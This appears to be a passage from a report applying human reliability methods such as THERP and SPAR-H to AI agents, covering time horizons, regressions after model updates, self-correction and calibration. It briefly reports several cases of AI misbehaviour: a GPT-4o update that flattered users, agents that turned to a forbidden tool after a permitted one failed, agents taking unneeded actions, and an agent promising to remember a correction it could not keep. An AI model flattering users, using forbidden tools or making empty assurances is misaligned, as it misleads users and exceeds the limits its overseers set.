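Agents have become able to finish much longer tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of early 2025, at 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a year later the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because METR had few tasks that long, and in May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

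METR has since added longer tasks. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed how METR estimates human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found that using different curves also lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Human time is also an uneven measure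 of difficulty, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and difficulty rises steadily only beyond 30 minutes.

A 50% success rate is also far below what an employer would accept. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time.

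### Rest, rotation and fresh runs

Operators recover with rest. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* cites evidence that even breaks shorter than 30 minutes delay work injuries, and warns that fewer than 11 hours between shifts leaves too little time to recover. Vigilance drops within half an hour, so supervisors can also rotate people between watchkeeping and other work.

Starting a new run completely restores an agent's performance, whereas pausing has no effect. When the work consists of separate items, such as 500 unrelated invoices, the simplest remedy is to give each item its own run. METR would not count such a batch as a long task, because many people or agents could divide it among themselves.

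An agent needs some of its history when its work builds on earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting older turns reduced self-conditioning, whereas telling the model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem. The study of context length recommends having the model restate the relevant evidence before it answers. An agent can also summarise its progress and continue from the summary, but it may then treat any error in the summary as fact, as Serval's model did with the altered count.

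Reminders can reduce a model's errors or cause new ones. When Serval supplied the exact count before each record, the irrelevant text caused counting errors in none of 20 episodes, compared with 15 without the reminder. But repeating all the rules before each record made the model misjudge duplicates within 25 steps in every episode. Listing the codes it had already seen, which was meant to help, made it miscount. A nurse might be irritated by a checklist repeated 400 times but could probably still keep count.

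Splitting a task into shorter subtasks does not help by itself if the hazard is constant. An agent with a half-life of two hours has an 84% chance of completing each of four half-hour subtasks, so its chance of completing all four is still 50%. If a reliable test after each subtask catches failures and the agent gets one more independent attempt, the chance rises to 97% for each subtask and 90% for all four. This estimate is optimistic for the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, where another attempt would not have helped.

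If an agent must handle many invoices in one run, the analyst can measure its equivalent of fatigue directly by placing the same invoices early in some runs and late in others. Reusing the invoices keeps differences in their difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of position. If the error rate at position 200 is twice the rate at position 1, the multiplier for that position is 2, and the system's operator can avoid the increase by starting a new run sooner.

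## Experience, training and version updates

Starting a new run clears any errors from an agent's context window, but it also clears whatever the agent learned there. Human operators keep much of what they learn, and human reliability methods count that experience as lowering the chance of error. An agent changes mainly when its developer replaces the model, and the new version can be worse at some tasks that the old one did well.

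### How operators gain and lose skill

SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 10 for diagnosis and by 3 for actions if an operator has little experience, which its manual defines as less than six months. High experience halves both probabilities. The nominal values are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for actions, so the estimated rate of diagnosis errors is one in ten for a newcomer and one in 200 for a veteran. HEART multiplies the error probability by up to 3 for inexperience but by up to 17 for unfamiliarity with a rare or new situation, so even a veteran's estimated error probability can be high in an emergency that nobody has seen before.

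*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces SPAR-H's values partly to THERP and partly to expert judgement. The THERP entries it matches to low experience suggest a factor of only 2. The 1995 version of SPAR-H rated experience and training separately, with a multiplier of 5 for experienced people with poor training but only 1 for inexperienced people with good training. Later versions put both on a single scale, which suits agents less well because an agent can have extensive training and no experience of the job.

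People get faster with practice in a fairly regular way. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the number built doubled. The usual formula for such a learning curve is:

time for attempt n = time for the first attempt × n^(−b)

A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32. A task that takes 10 minutes the first time would take 8 minutes the second time, 6.4 the fourth and about 2.3 the hundredth. Errors usually become rarer too, but they are harder to measure than time. The formula describes groups better than individuals. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues found in 2000 that an exponential curve, which levels off sooner, usually fits one person's improvement better.

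Skills fade without use. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found little loss within a day of training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Skill loss was greater for mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy than for physical ones.

Partly for this reason, reactor operators in the United States have to keep requalifying. A licence lasts six years. Federal rules require continuous training in cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. The training covers changes to the plant and its procedures, and crews use simulators to practise emergencies they may never meet. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision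 before returning to normal duty.

### Why an agent repeats a corrected error

A model can learn from examples in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt includes three invoices with the correct account codes, the model will usually code a fourth the same way. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window.

Suppose a manager tells an agent on Monday that one supplier's prices already include tax. The agent apologises, corrects the payment and writes that it will remember. On Tuesday, a new run starts with the same weights and original prompt as Monday's. Neither contains the correction, so the agent is as likely to make the error as before. Its promise was a plausible continuation of the conversation and had no effect outside it. The provider might use the conversation to train a later version, but that could take months and might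 not fix this error.

Time in service doesn't measure an agent's experience, so an analyst shouldn't halve the error probability because an agent has processed invoices for a year. An agent also doesn't lose skill through lack of practice. It can prepare the annual accounts as well after an eleven-month gap as after one day, provided the tax rules haven't changed.

The simplest way to make a correction last is to add it to the standing instructions. Many agents also have a memory, a store of text or records outside the model. The surrounding software saves information there and puts relevant parts back into the context window in later runs.

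Memory can help a lot when tasks resemble one another. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Zora Wang and colleagues had an agent extract reusable routines from earlier work on websites, and its success rate on one benchmark was 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for an agent without them. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's success at a number puzzle rose from about 10% to 99% once it had saved a program it could reuse to solve the puzzle. The second result is a special case because that one program solved nearly every later puzzle, while an invoice agent's lessons would be more varied.

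An agent's memory also loses information. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models on 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model without access to the history would score almost nothing. When a model summarised the history in its own notes, information lost during the writing accounted for 80% of the shortfall in accuracy, or about 47 percentage points. When the software stored the original text and searched it for relevant passages, most of the shortfall came from failing to find the right one. A correction can therefore be left out of the notes, or be stored but not retrieved.

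Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes a model's weights and so affects every later run. It can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which targeted edits to a model lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks. A clerk who learns a new tax rule is unlikely to get worse at copying addresses, but an agent fine-tuned on the rule might, so the analyst has to check both tasks.

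### Regressions

An update to a model changes every copy of an agent at once, and the copies share any new weakness. By contrast, when one of a company's 20 clerks retires, the other 19 still work as they did before.

In software engineering, a regression is a failure after an update in something that used to work. For example, suppose an update raises an invoice agent's accuracy from 90% to 93% on the same 1,000 invoices:

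| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The agent is newly right on 7% of the invoices and newly wrong on 4%, a net gain of 3 points. The regression rate is 4% of all invoices, or 4.4% of those the old version got right (40/900). Published figures use both definitions.

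The update reduces the number of errors from 100 to 70, but it could still lead to more wrong payments. Suppose a clerk had learned which kinds of invoice the old version got wrong and checked all of them by hand, so that none of the 100 errors led to a wrong payment. After the update, the same checks would catch 30 errors and miss 40.

This example assumes that a version always gets the same result on the same invoice. If every invoice had an independent 90% chance of success in each run, 9% of invoices would look newly wrong (0.9 × 0.1) and another 9% newly right in the second of two runs of an unchanged model. Distinguishing regressions from chance therefore requires running each version several times.

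### Measured regression rates

The newest measurements come from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked each of three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To see what chance could produce, they shuffled the results between versions 1,000 times, and almost no question met both conditions. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of questions that changed reliably.

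| Update | Test | Average accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
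| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average rose, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. These rates probably overstate the rate in routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models succeeded only some of the time. They also cover only one company's models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

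Testing each version once would have missed most of these regressions. For every comparison, including a direct one between GPT-5.4 and Sol, Xu and Wu also drew one run at random from each version. Performance on a question had become reliably worse in 202 cases, but the single runs showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. The single runs also showed 88 such changes that the full data did not confirm. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern in two small Llama models. A single test missed 42% of the reliable changes, and about a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable.

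Regression rates can be far higher in small models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55%. In the worst case, an update to Mistral's model raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed more than half of the problems that the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per question, with random sampling turned off, so some of these changes may reflect near-ties between possible outputs rather than lost ability.

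Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict regressions without knowing the right answer, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. None worked for every task and every update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This changed overall accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old version also failed some requests that the new one would have got right.

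### Regressions in agents

An update can also change the kind of error an agent makes. Toloka, which sells data and evaluations for AI, tested agents on 711 business workflows in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. Every version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 at matching settings, although two of them had beaten it on most public tests of agents. The newer agents more often found the right information but then took unneeded actions, such as creating duplicate records. In workflows that went from reliably working to reliably failing, two-thirds of the failures were unneeded actions or wrong written values, and almost none were failures to find information. If an invoice agent changed in this way, a company that had been checking for missed payments would need to start checking for duplicate payments.

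Sometimes the new model does the task correctly but in a form that the surrounding software cannot use. In Xu and Wu's study, Sol lost 3.9 points on following instructions, but only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person would hardly notice such differences, but a payment program that expects a bare number may reject a number in bold type. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual trial of Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data.

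Developers often tune an agent's software to one model. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for running research agents on an organisation's own computers, cites a benchmark on which a stronger model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. When the system's developers added a model from a different family, the model's accuracy was 46.7% at first and 56.3% in the final version. They traced the low first score to two faults in the software that read the model's output, one of which made the scoring program miss correct answers in bold type.

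An agent's memory may not carry over intact after an update either. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, one model was 9.9 points more accurate with the other's notes than with its own, while the other was 13.3 points less accurate when it used the first model's notes. This is probably because one model wrote better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 65%. Records with fixed fields, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", transferred with almost no change in accuracy.

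Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes. Without the original history, no repair brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, repair reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. An organisation that wants its agent's lessons to outlast the model should therefore keep the original records as well as the summaries.

### Updates that went wrong

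The best-known withdrawal of an update involved a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and began withdrawing it three days later. By the company's account, the update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Users who enjoy flattery may rate flattering answers highly, so user approval can rise as the behaviour gets worse.

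The quality of a model's output can also fall when its weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated errors.

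An unannounced change is harder to establish. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, the evaluator influenced the agents' preferences in all eight runs. In June, with the same model name and procedure, it did so in none. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Such a sharp reversal is unlikely to be chance, but a fault in the serving system could also have caused it. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, the published safety tests may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

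Scoring can also make a model appear to decline. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. The first version of their study had tested only prime numbers, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could appear to lose its ability on such a test merely by switching its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". Half of the numbers in the final version were not prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, close to GPT-4's score in June. The study also counted code as failing when the newer model had put formatting marks around it. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which could break a customer's software, but the results were weak evidence that the model had become less capable.

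### Requalifying an agent

After a training course, an operator can still do nearly everything they could do before, so their past record remains a good guide. An agent's record applies to one version in one set-up. Suppose an agent handles 200 kinds of task reliably, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting worse in an update, which is similar to the rates in Xu and Wu's study where average performance rose. The chance that none of the 200 gets worse is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The risk is probably lower for tasks that the old version almost never failed, but even at 0.5% for each task, the chance that none gets worse is only about 37%.

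The old record is still useful for designing the new test. It shows which situations occur, which errors do harm and which cases were difficult, and the logs supply realistic invoices with known correct payments. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on two sets of cases. A fixed set allows direct comparison with earlier versions, while a fresh set shows how the agent copes with requests that have changed since then. *RADE* also proposes measuring how often the type of outcome changes:

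drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

For an invoice agent, the outcomes might be to pay, to refuse or to refer the invoice to a person. A change in outcome between versions may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies cases for someone to inspect. It would also miss a payment of the wrong amount if both versions chose to pay, so the analyst has to check the amounts separately.

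The number of runs depends on how small a regression the analyst needs to detect. If the error rate for one kind of invoice has risen to 20%, 14 runs on different invoices have about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If the rate is still 1%, 14 runs will include an error 13% of the time, so a single error should lead to more runs rather than to rejecting the update. Doing 14 runs for each of 200 kinds of task would take 2,800 runs, which is feasible. But if the error rate rose tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, it would take about 300 runs per kind of task to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. Most organisations could not check that many results for every kind of task, so they would have to reserve such testing for the most harmful errors.

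The rules for reactor operators suggest what else a retest should include:

| Reactor operator | Agent |
|---|---|
| Tests at fixed intervals | A full test whenever the model, prompt, tools or memory changes, and a short one at fixed intervals in case the provider has changed something unannounced |
| Simulator practice for rare emergencies | Repeated runs of rare but harmful situations |
| Training on changes to the plant | A check that the surrounding software can read the new model's output and that the new model can use the old memory |
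| Supervised shifts after an absence | A period in which a person approves each of the new version's payments |

One retest covers every copy of a model version, whereas each operator has to requalify individually. But a failed retest is harder to deal with than a failed requalification, because a plant can fill the operator's shift with someone else. If a new version does worse on some tasks, an organisation can keep using the old one for them, but only until the provider retires it. The organisation therefore needs to test the new version well before that date, to leave time to hand those tasks to a person or a different model.

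## Noticing and correcting one's own errors

Retests measure how often an agent makes errors, but not how often it corrects them before they do harm. For human operators, accounting for such corrections can cut an estimated error probability by a factor of ten.

### How analysts credit recovery

In a 1980 draft of the THERP handbook from Sandia National Laboratories, recovery from error is a separate step. The analyst first estimates how likely each error is, and then how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the error occurs and remains.

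The analyst also has to identify what would reveal the error. *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) sets out rules for the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, which American nuclear plants use. Under these rules, an operator's own review counts only if a second cue, such as an alarm or a later step in the procedure, would make the operator revisit the decision, and if enough time remains after the cue to think and act.

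Heo, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants*, give 0.1 as the method's basic probability that self-review fails. The analyst then raises this value, p, if little time is left, using formulas from THERP:

| Time left for recovery | Probability that recovery fails | With p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Under 15 minutes | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.55 |
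| 15 to 30 minutes | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.23 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.145 |
| Over 60 minutes | p | 0.10 |

An alarm may leave the operator 20 minutes to correct an error, with a 0.23 probability of failing to do so. If the error itself has a probability of 0.01, the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.01 × 0.23, or 0.0023.

In this method, self-review does not reduce the estimated probability of error if the operator has misread data, misinterpreted an instruction or deliberately broken a rule. Another person may still notice some of these errors. For example, an extra crew member halves the probability that a misinterpreted instruction goes uncorrected.

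There is little evidence for these values. Heo and colleagues write that the THERP formulas have no technical basis for this use, and that simulator studies record too few failed recoveries to estimate the probability directly. Most methods rarely consider recovery from a wrong diagnosis. Presley and colleagues wrote their rules because analysts had interpreted the earlier guidance differently and could give similar actions probabilities that differed by orders of magnitude.

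### Slips and mistakes in people

People should find slips easier to notice than mistakes, because a slip conflicts with what the person meant to do. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, use the example of making coffee. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine instead of water can notice the departure from their plan. But if they wrongly believe that the water must boil first, they are following their plan, so only the result or another person can reveal the mistake.

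*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarises two laboratory studies of how people detect their own errors. Each study had 16 participants, who thought aloud as they worked. The table shows the share of their errors that they detected themselves.

| Task | Slips and lapses | Mistakes in applying a rule | Mistakes in reasoning without a rule |
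|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics problems (Allwood, 1984) | 87% | 52% | Not given |
| First set of database tasks (Rizzo and colleagues, 1987) | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Second set of database tasks (Rizzo and colleagues, 1987) | 95% | 94% | 68% |

The expected gap appears in the first and third rows but not in the second, so it depends on the task as well as on the type of error.

Rates of self-detection vary even more outside the laboratory. The psychologist Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes from diaries for *Detection of Everyday Errors*. According to Alexander, another person had to intervene in only 15.6% of cases, but a diary can't include errors that nobody noticed. In a 1962 hospital study, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them.

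Alexander also analysed 245 incidents that airline pilots reported. Among the cases where the source of detection was clear, the person who made the error detected it in 24% and air traffic control in 53%. Slips and mistakes did not differ significantly. But pilots mostly report errors that led to a problem, so the sample probably omits many slips that they corrected at once.

SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a reference page on aviation safety, gives average detection rates of 86% for errors in well-practised actions, 73% for errors in applying rules and 70% for errors in reasoning. People both detect and correct about 70%, 50% and 25% of these errors, respectively. SKYbrary does not cite a source for these figures. The distinction between detecting and correcting an error matters because a pilot may realise that a plan is wrong without knowing what to do instead.

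### Faults that agents can see

An agent gets a clear cue when a tool returns an error message, which may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that injected tool faults reduced most models' accuracy only slightly.

However, about 90% of the faults, such as time-outs, were easy to recognise, and only 5% were incomplete data that an agent might mistake for a full result. The agents encountered faults on only about 2% of all calls, so they would have received incomplete data in roughly one call in 1,000. The study is therefore good evidence of recovery from clearly signalled faults, but provides little evidence about silent ones.

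Agents seem to do worse when nothing signals the error, as with the altered count in Serval's ledger and the misread tool outputs in Barke and colleagues' logs. Trying another approach can also do harm, as when agents in Sehwag and colleagues' tests turned to a forbidden tool after the permitted one failed.

### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

The simplest way to try to get a model to correct its errors is to tell it to check its answer. Jie Huang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-4 on school mathematics problems, without telling it whether its answers were right. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, so the error rate more than doubled. They pointed out that some earlier experiments reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which an agent can't do in real use.

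*Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites later work with similar conclusions. Prompting a model to correct itself rarely helped without outside feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It also sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it does not apply that knowledge to its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and then letting the model continue. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected this when the user had written it, but left it alone in its own answer. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

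blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

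Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem, because the model would not have made many of them itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore accounts for a small but measurable share of real uncorrected errors. In the other cases, the model may not have known the right answer.

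Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in ordinary sets of example answers contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Because every test item contained an error, this result does not show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

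Reasoning models learn from text with many more corrections. In two collections of their output, the median example contained 30 words that signal a correction in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui had several reasoning models continue from an error in their own text, the most common first word was also one that signals a correction. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers.

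Training can also target self-correction directly. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt at mathematics problems. A second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before this training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The older finding that models can't correct their own reasoning therefore doesn't always hold for models trained to do so. But these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and problems with a single right answer, so they don't show how often a current agent would notice that it had misunderstood an invoice.

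### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that can't correct an error may still give a useful warning by reporting low confidence. How useful the warning is depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on successes than on failures. To measure discrimination, researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. If ties count as half, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

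Suppose three agents each process 100 invoices and get 80 right, and a manager has time to check the 20 invoices with the lowest confidence.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Errors the manager finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every invoice | Yes | 0.50 | About 4 of 20 |
| B | 90% on 80 invoices (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | Yes | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |
| C | 100% on 80 invoices (all right), 90% on 20 (all wrong) | No | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

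Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the manager choose which invoices to check. The manager finds all of Agent C's errors, even though Agent C is badly overconfident about them.

After each task in the Princeton study, the agent reviewed its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Calibration and discrimination were both slightly weaker on GAIA's harder questions.

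An agent's calibration can improve without better self-knowledge if the agent succeeds more often. An agent that always states 95% confidence is overconfident by 45 percentage points if it succeeds half the time, but by only 5 points if it succeeds 90% of the time. Some of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from higher accuracy, which would also explain why discrimination did not improve too on GAIA. The τ-bench results are less precise than they look, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of 130 runs (five on each of 26 tasks) provides only 13 failures to compare.

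Reasoning seems to improve calibration. Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues reported in 2025 that in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning.

Schneier and Sanders's claim that models are as confident when wrong as when right is therefore too sweeping. If it were true of every agent, discrimination would have stayed at chance level on τ-bench, but it improved. The claim is still a reasonable warning for open-ended work like GAIA's, where good calibration can hide weak discrimination. Schneier and Sanders were also writing about how confident an answer sounds, whereas Rabanser and colleagues asked for a numerical confidence score. An agent may state an invented policy confidently and give it a low score only when asked.

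### How much recovery to credit

An analyst should not apply the human recovery value of 0.1 to an agent. The requirement for a second cue is more useful. If a bank rejects a payment because the account number is invalid, the agent has new information and may well correct the number, whereas an instruction to "check your work" provides none.

The human values also never exceed 1, which assumes that a review can fail to help but can't make matters worse. For an agent, the analyst needs to include the correct results that a review spoils. If *e* is the error rate before the review, *f* the share of errors it fixes and *b* the share of correct results it spoils:

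error rate after review = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × b

If 5% of results are wrong, a review that fixes 40% of the errors but spoils 3% of the correct results raises the error rate to 5.85%. To lower it, the review would have to spoil fewer than about 2.1% of the correct results.

The analyst can measure both shares by restarting recorded runs just before the review, some with errors and some without. The errors should come from the agent's own earlier runs, since Tsui's results suggest that artificial errors are easier to catch. The review has to happen before the agent sends a payment it can't reverse. If the agent's confidence is used to decide which payments go to a person, the analyst should test how well it separates correct payments from wrong ones on those invoices, because a good score on airline bookings may not carry over.

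## Differences between people and identical copies of a model

Two clerks can catch each other's errors partly because they differ in training, habits and attention. Copies of a model have the same weights, so only chance and the text each one receives can make them behave differently. This affects how to interpret an average error rate and how useful a second check is.

### Lasting differences and chance differences

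A human error probability is an average over people who differ, so analysts usually give it as a distribution. In THERP, a value of 0.003 with an "error factor" of 3 means the probability should lie between 0.001 and 0.009 for about 90% of the people and conditions it covers.

People doing the same task can differ widely in how many errors they make. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million tests of each program, six programs never failed, the median program failed 97 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, more than all the others combined. The average was about 700 failures, but few programs had a total close to that.

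A manager can use lasting differences between people, for instance by giving the difficult invoices to the most careful clerk. With identical copies of a model, if one copy has just paid the wrong amount, another copy with the same prompt is no more careful, although the result can vary from one run to the next.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation with a score they call outcome consistency:

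outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Each task contributes (2p − 1)² to the score, where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The contribution is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 0.9 gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, so the score drops quickly even when failures are fairly rare.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models in the Princeton study, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The true consistency was probably even lower, because this formula overestimates consistency when there are only five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but would average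 about 0.2 over five runs.

A high score does not mean that an agent is good. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of all runs:

| Agent | Success rate by task | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| B | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |

Some benchmarks measure what an agent is capable of by counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. A company that pays each invoice once needs the agent to succeed every time, and by that measure agent A is much worse than it first appears. But agent A's errors are easier to fix. If there is a reliable way to test the results, running agent A again will nearly always help, whereas agent B will keep failing the same tasks.

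*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always completes, those it never completes and those with mixed results. It concludes that steering an agent back to the usual successful sequence of tool calls would help most with the mixed group. However, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that gave more consistent answers were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, although that relationship depended heavily on one of the consistency tests.

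### THERP's levels of dependence

If one copy of agent B checks the work of another, it will fail on exactly the tasks that the first copy got wrong. In THERP's terms, the two copies are completely dependent. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the checker's error probability once the first person has made an error. These are the formulas the previous section gave for recovery. In this table, k is the checker's error probability without dependence, and both people have an error probability of 0.01.

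| Level | Formula | Checker's error probability | Probability that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of level can therefore change the rate of uncorrected errors by a factor of 100. Analysts choose the level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Place and time matter little for copies of a model, which can run in different countries a month apart and still have the same weaknesses.

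Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one:

checker's error probability = a + (1 − a) × k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0% at the zero level and rises to 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100% at the successive levels above it. These values have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

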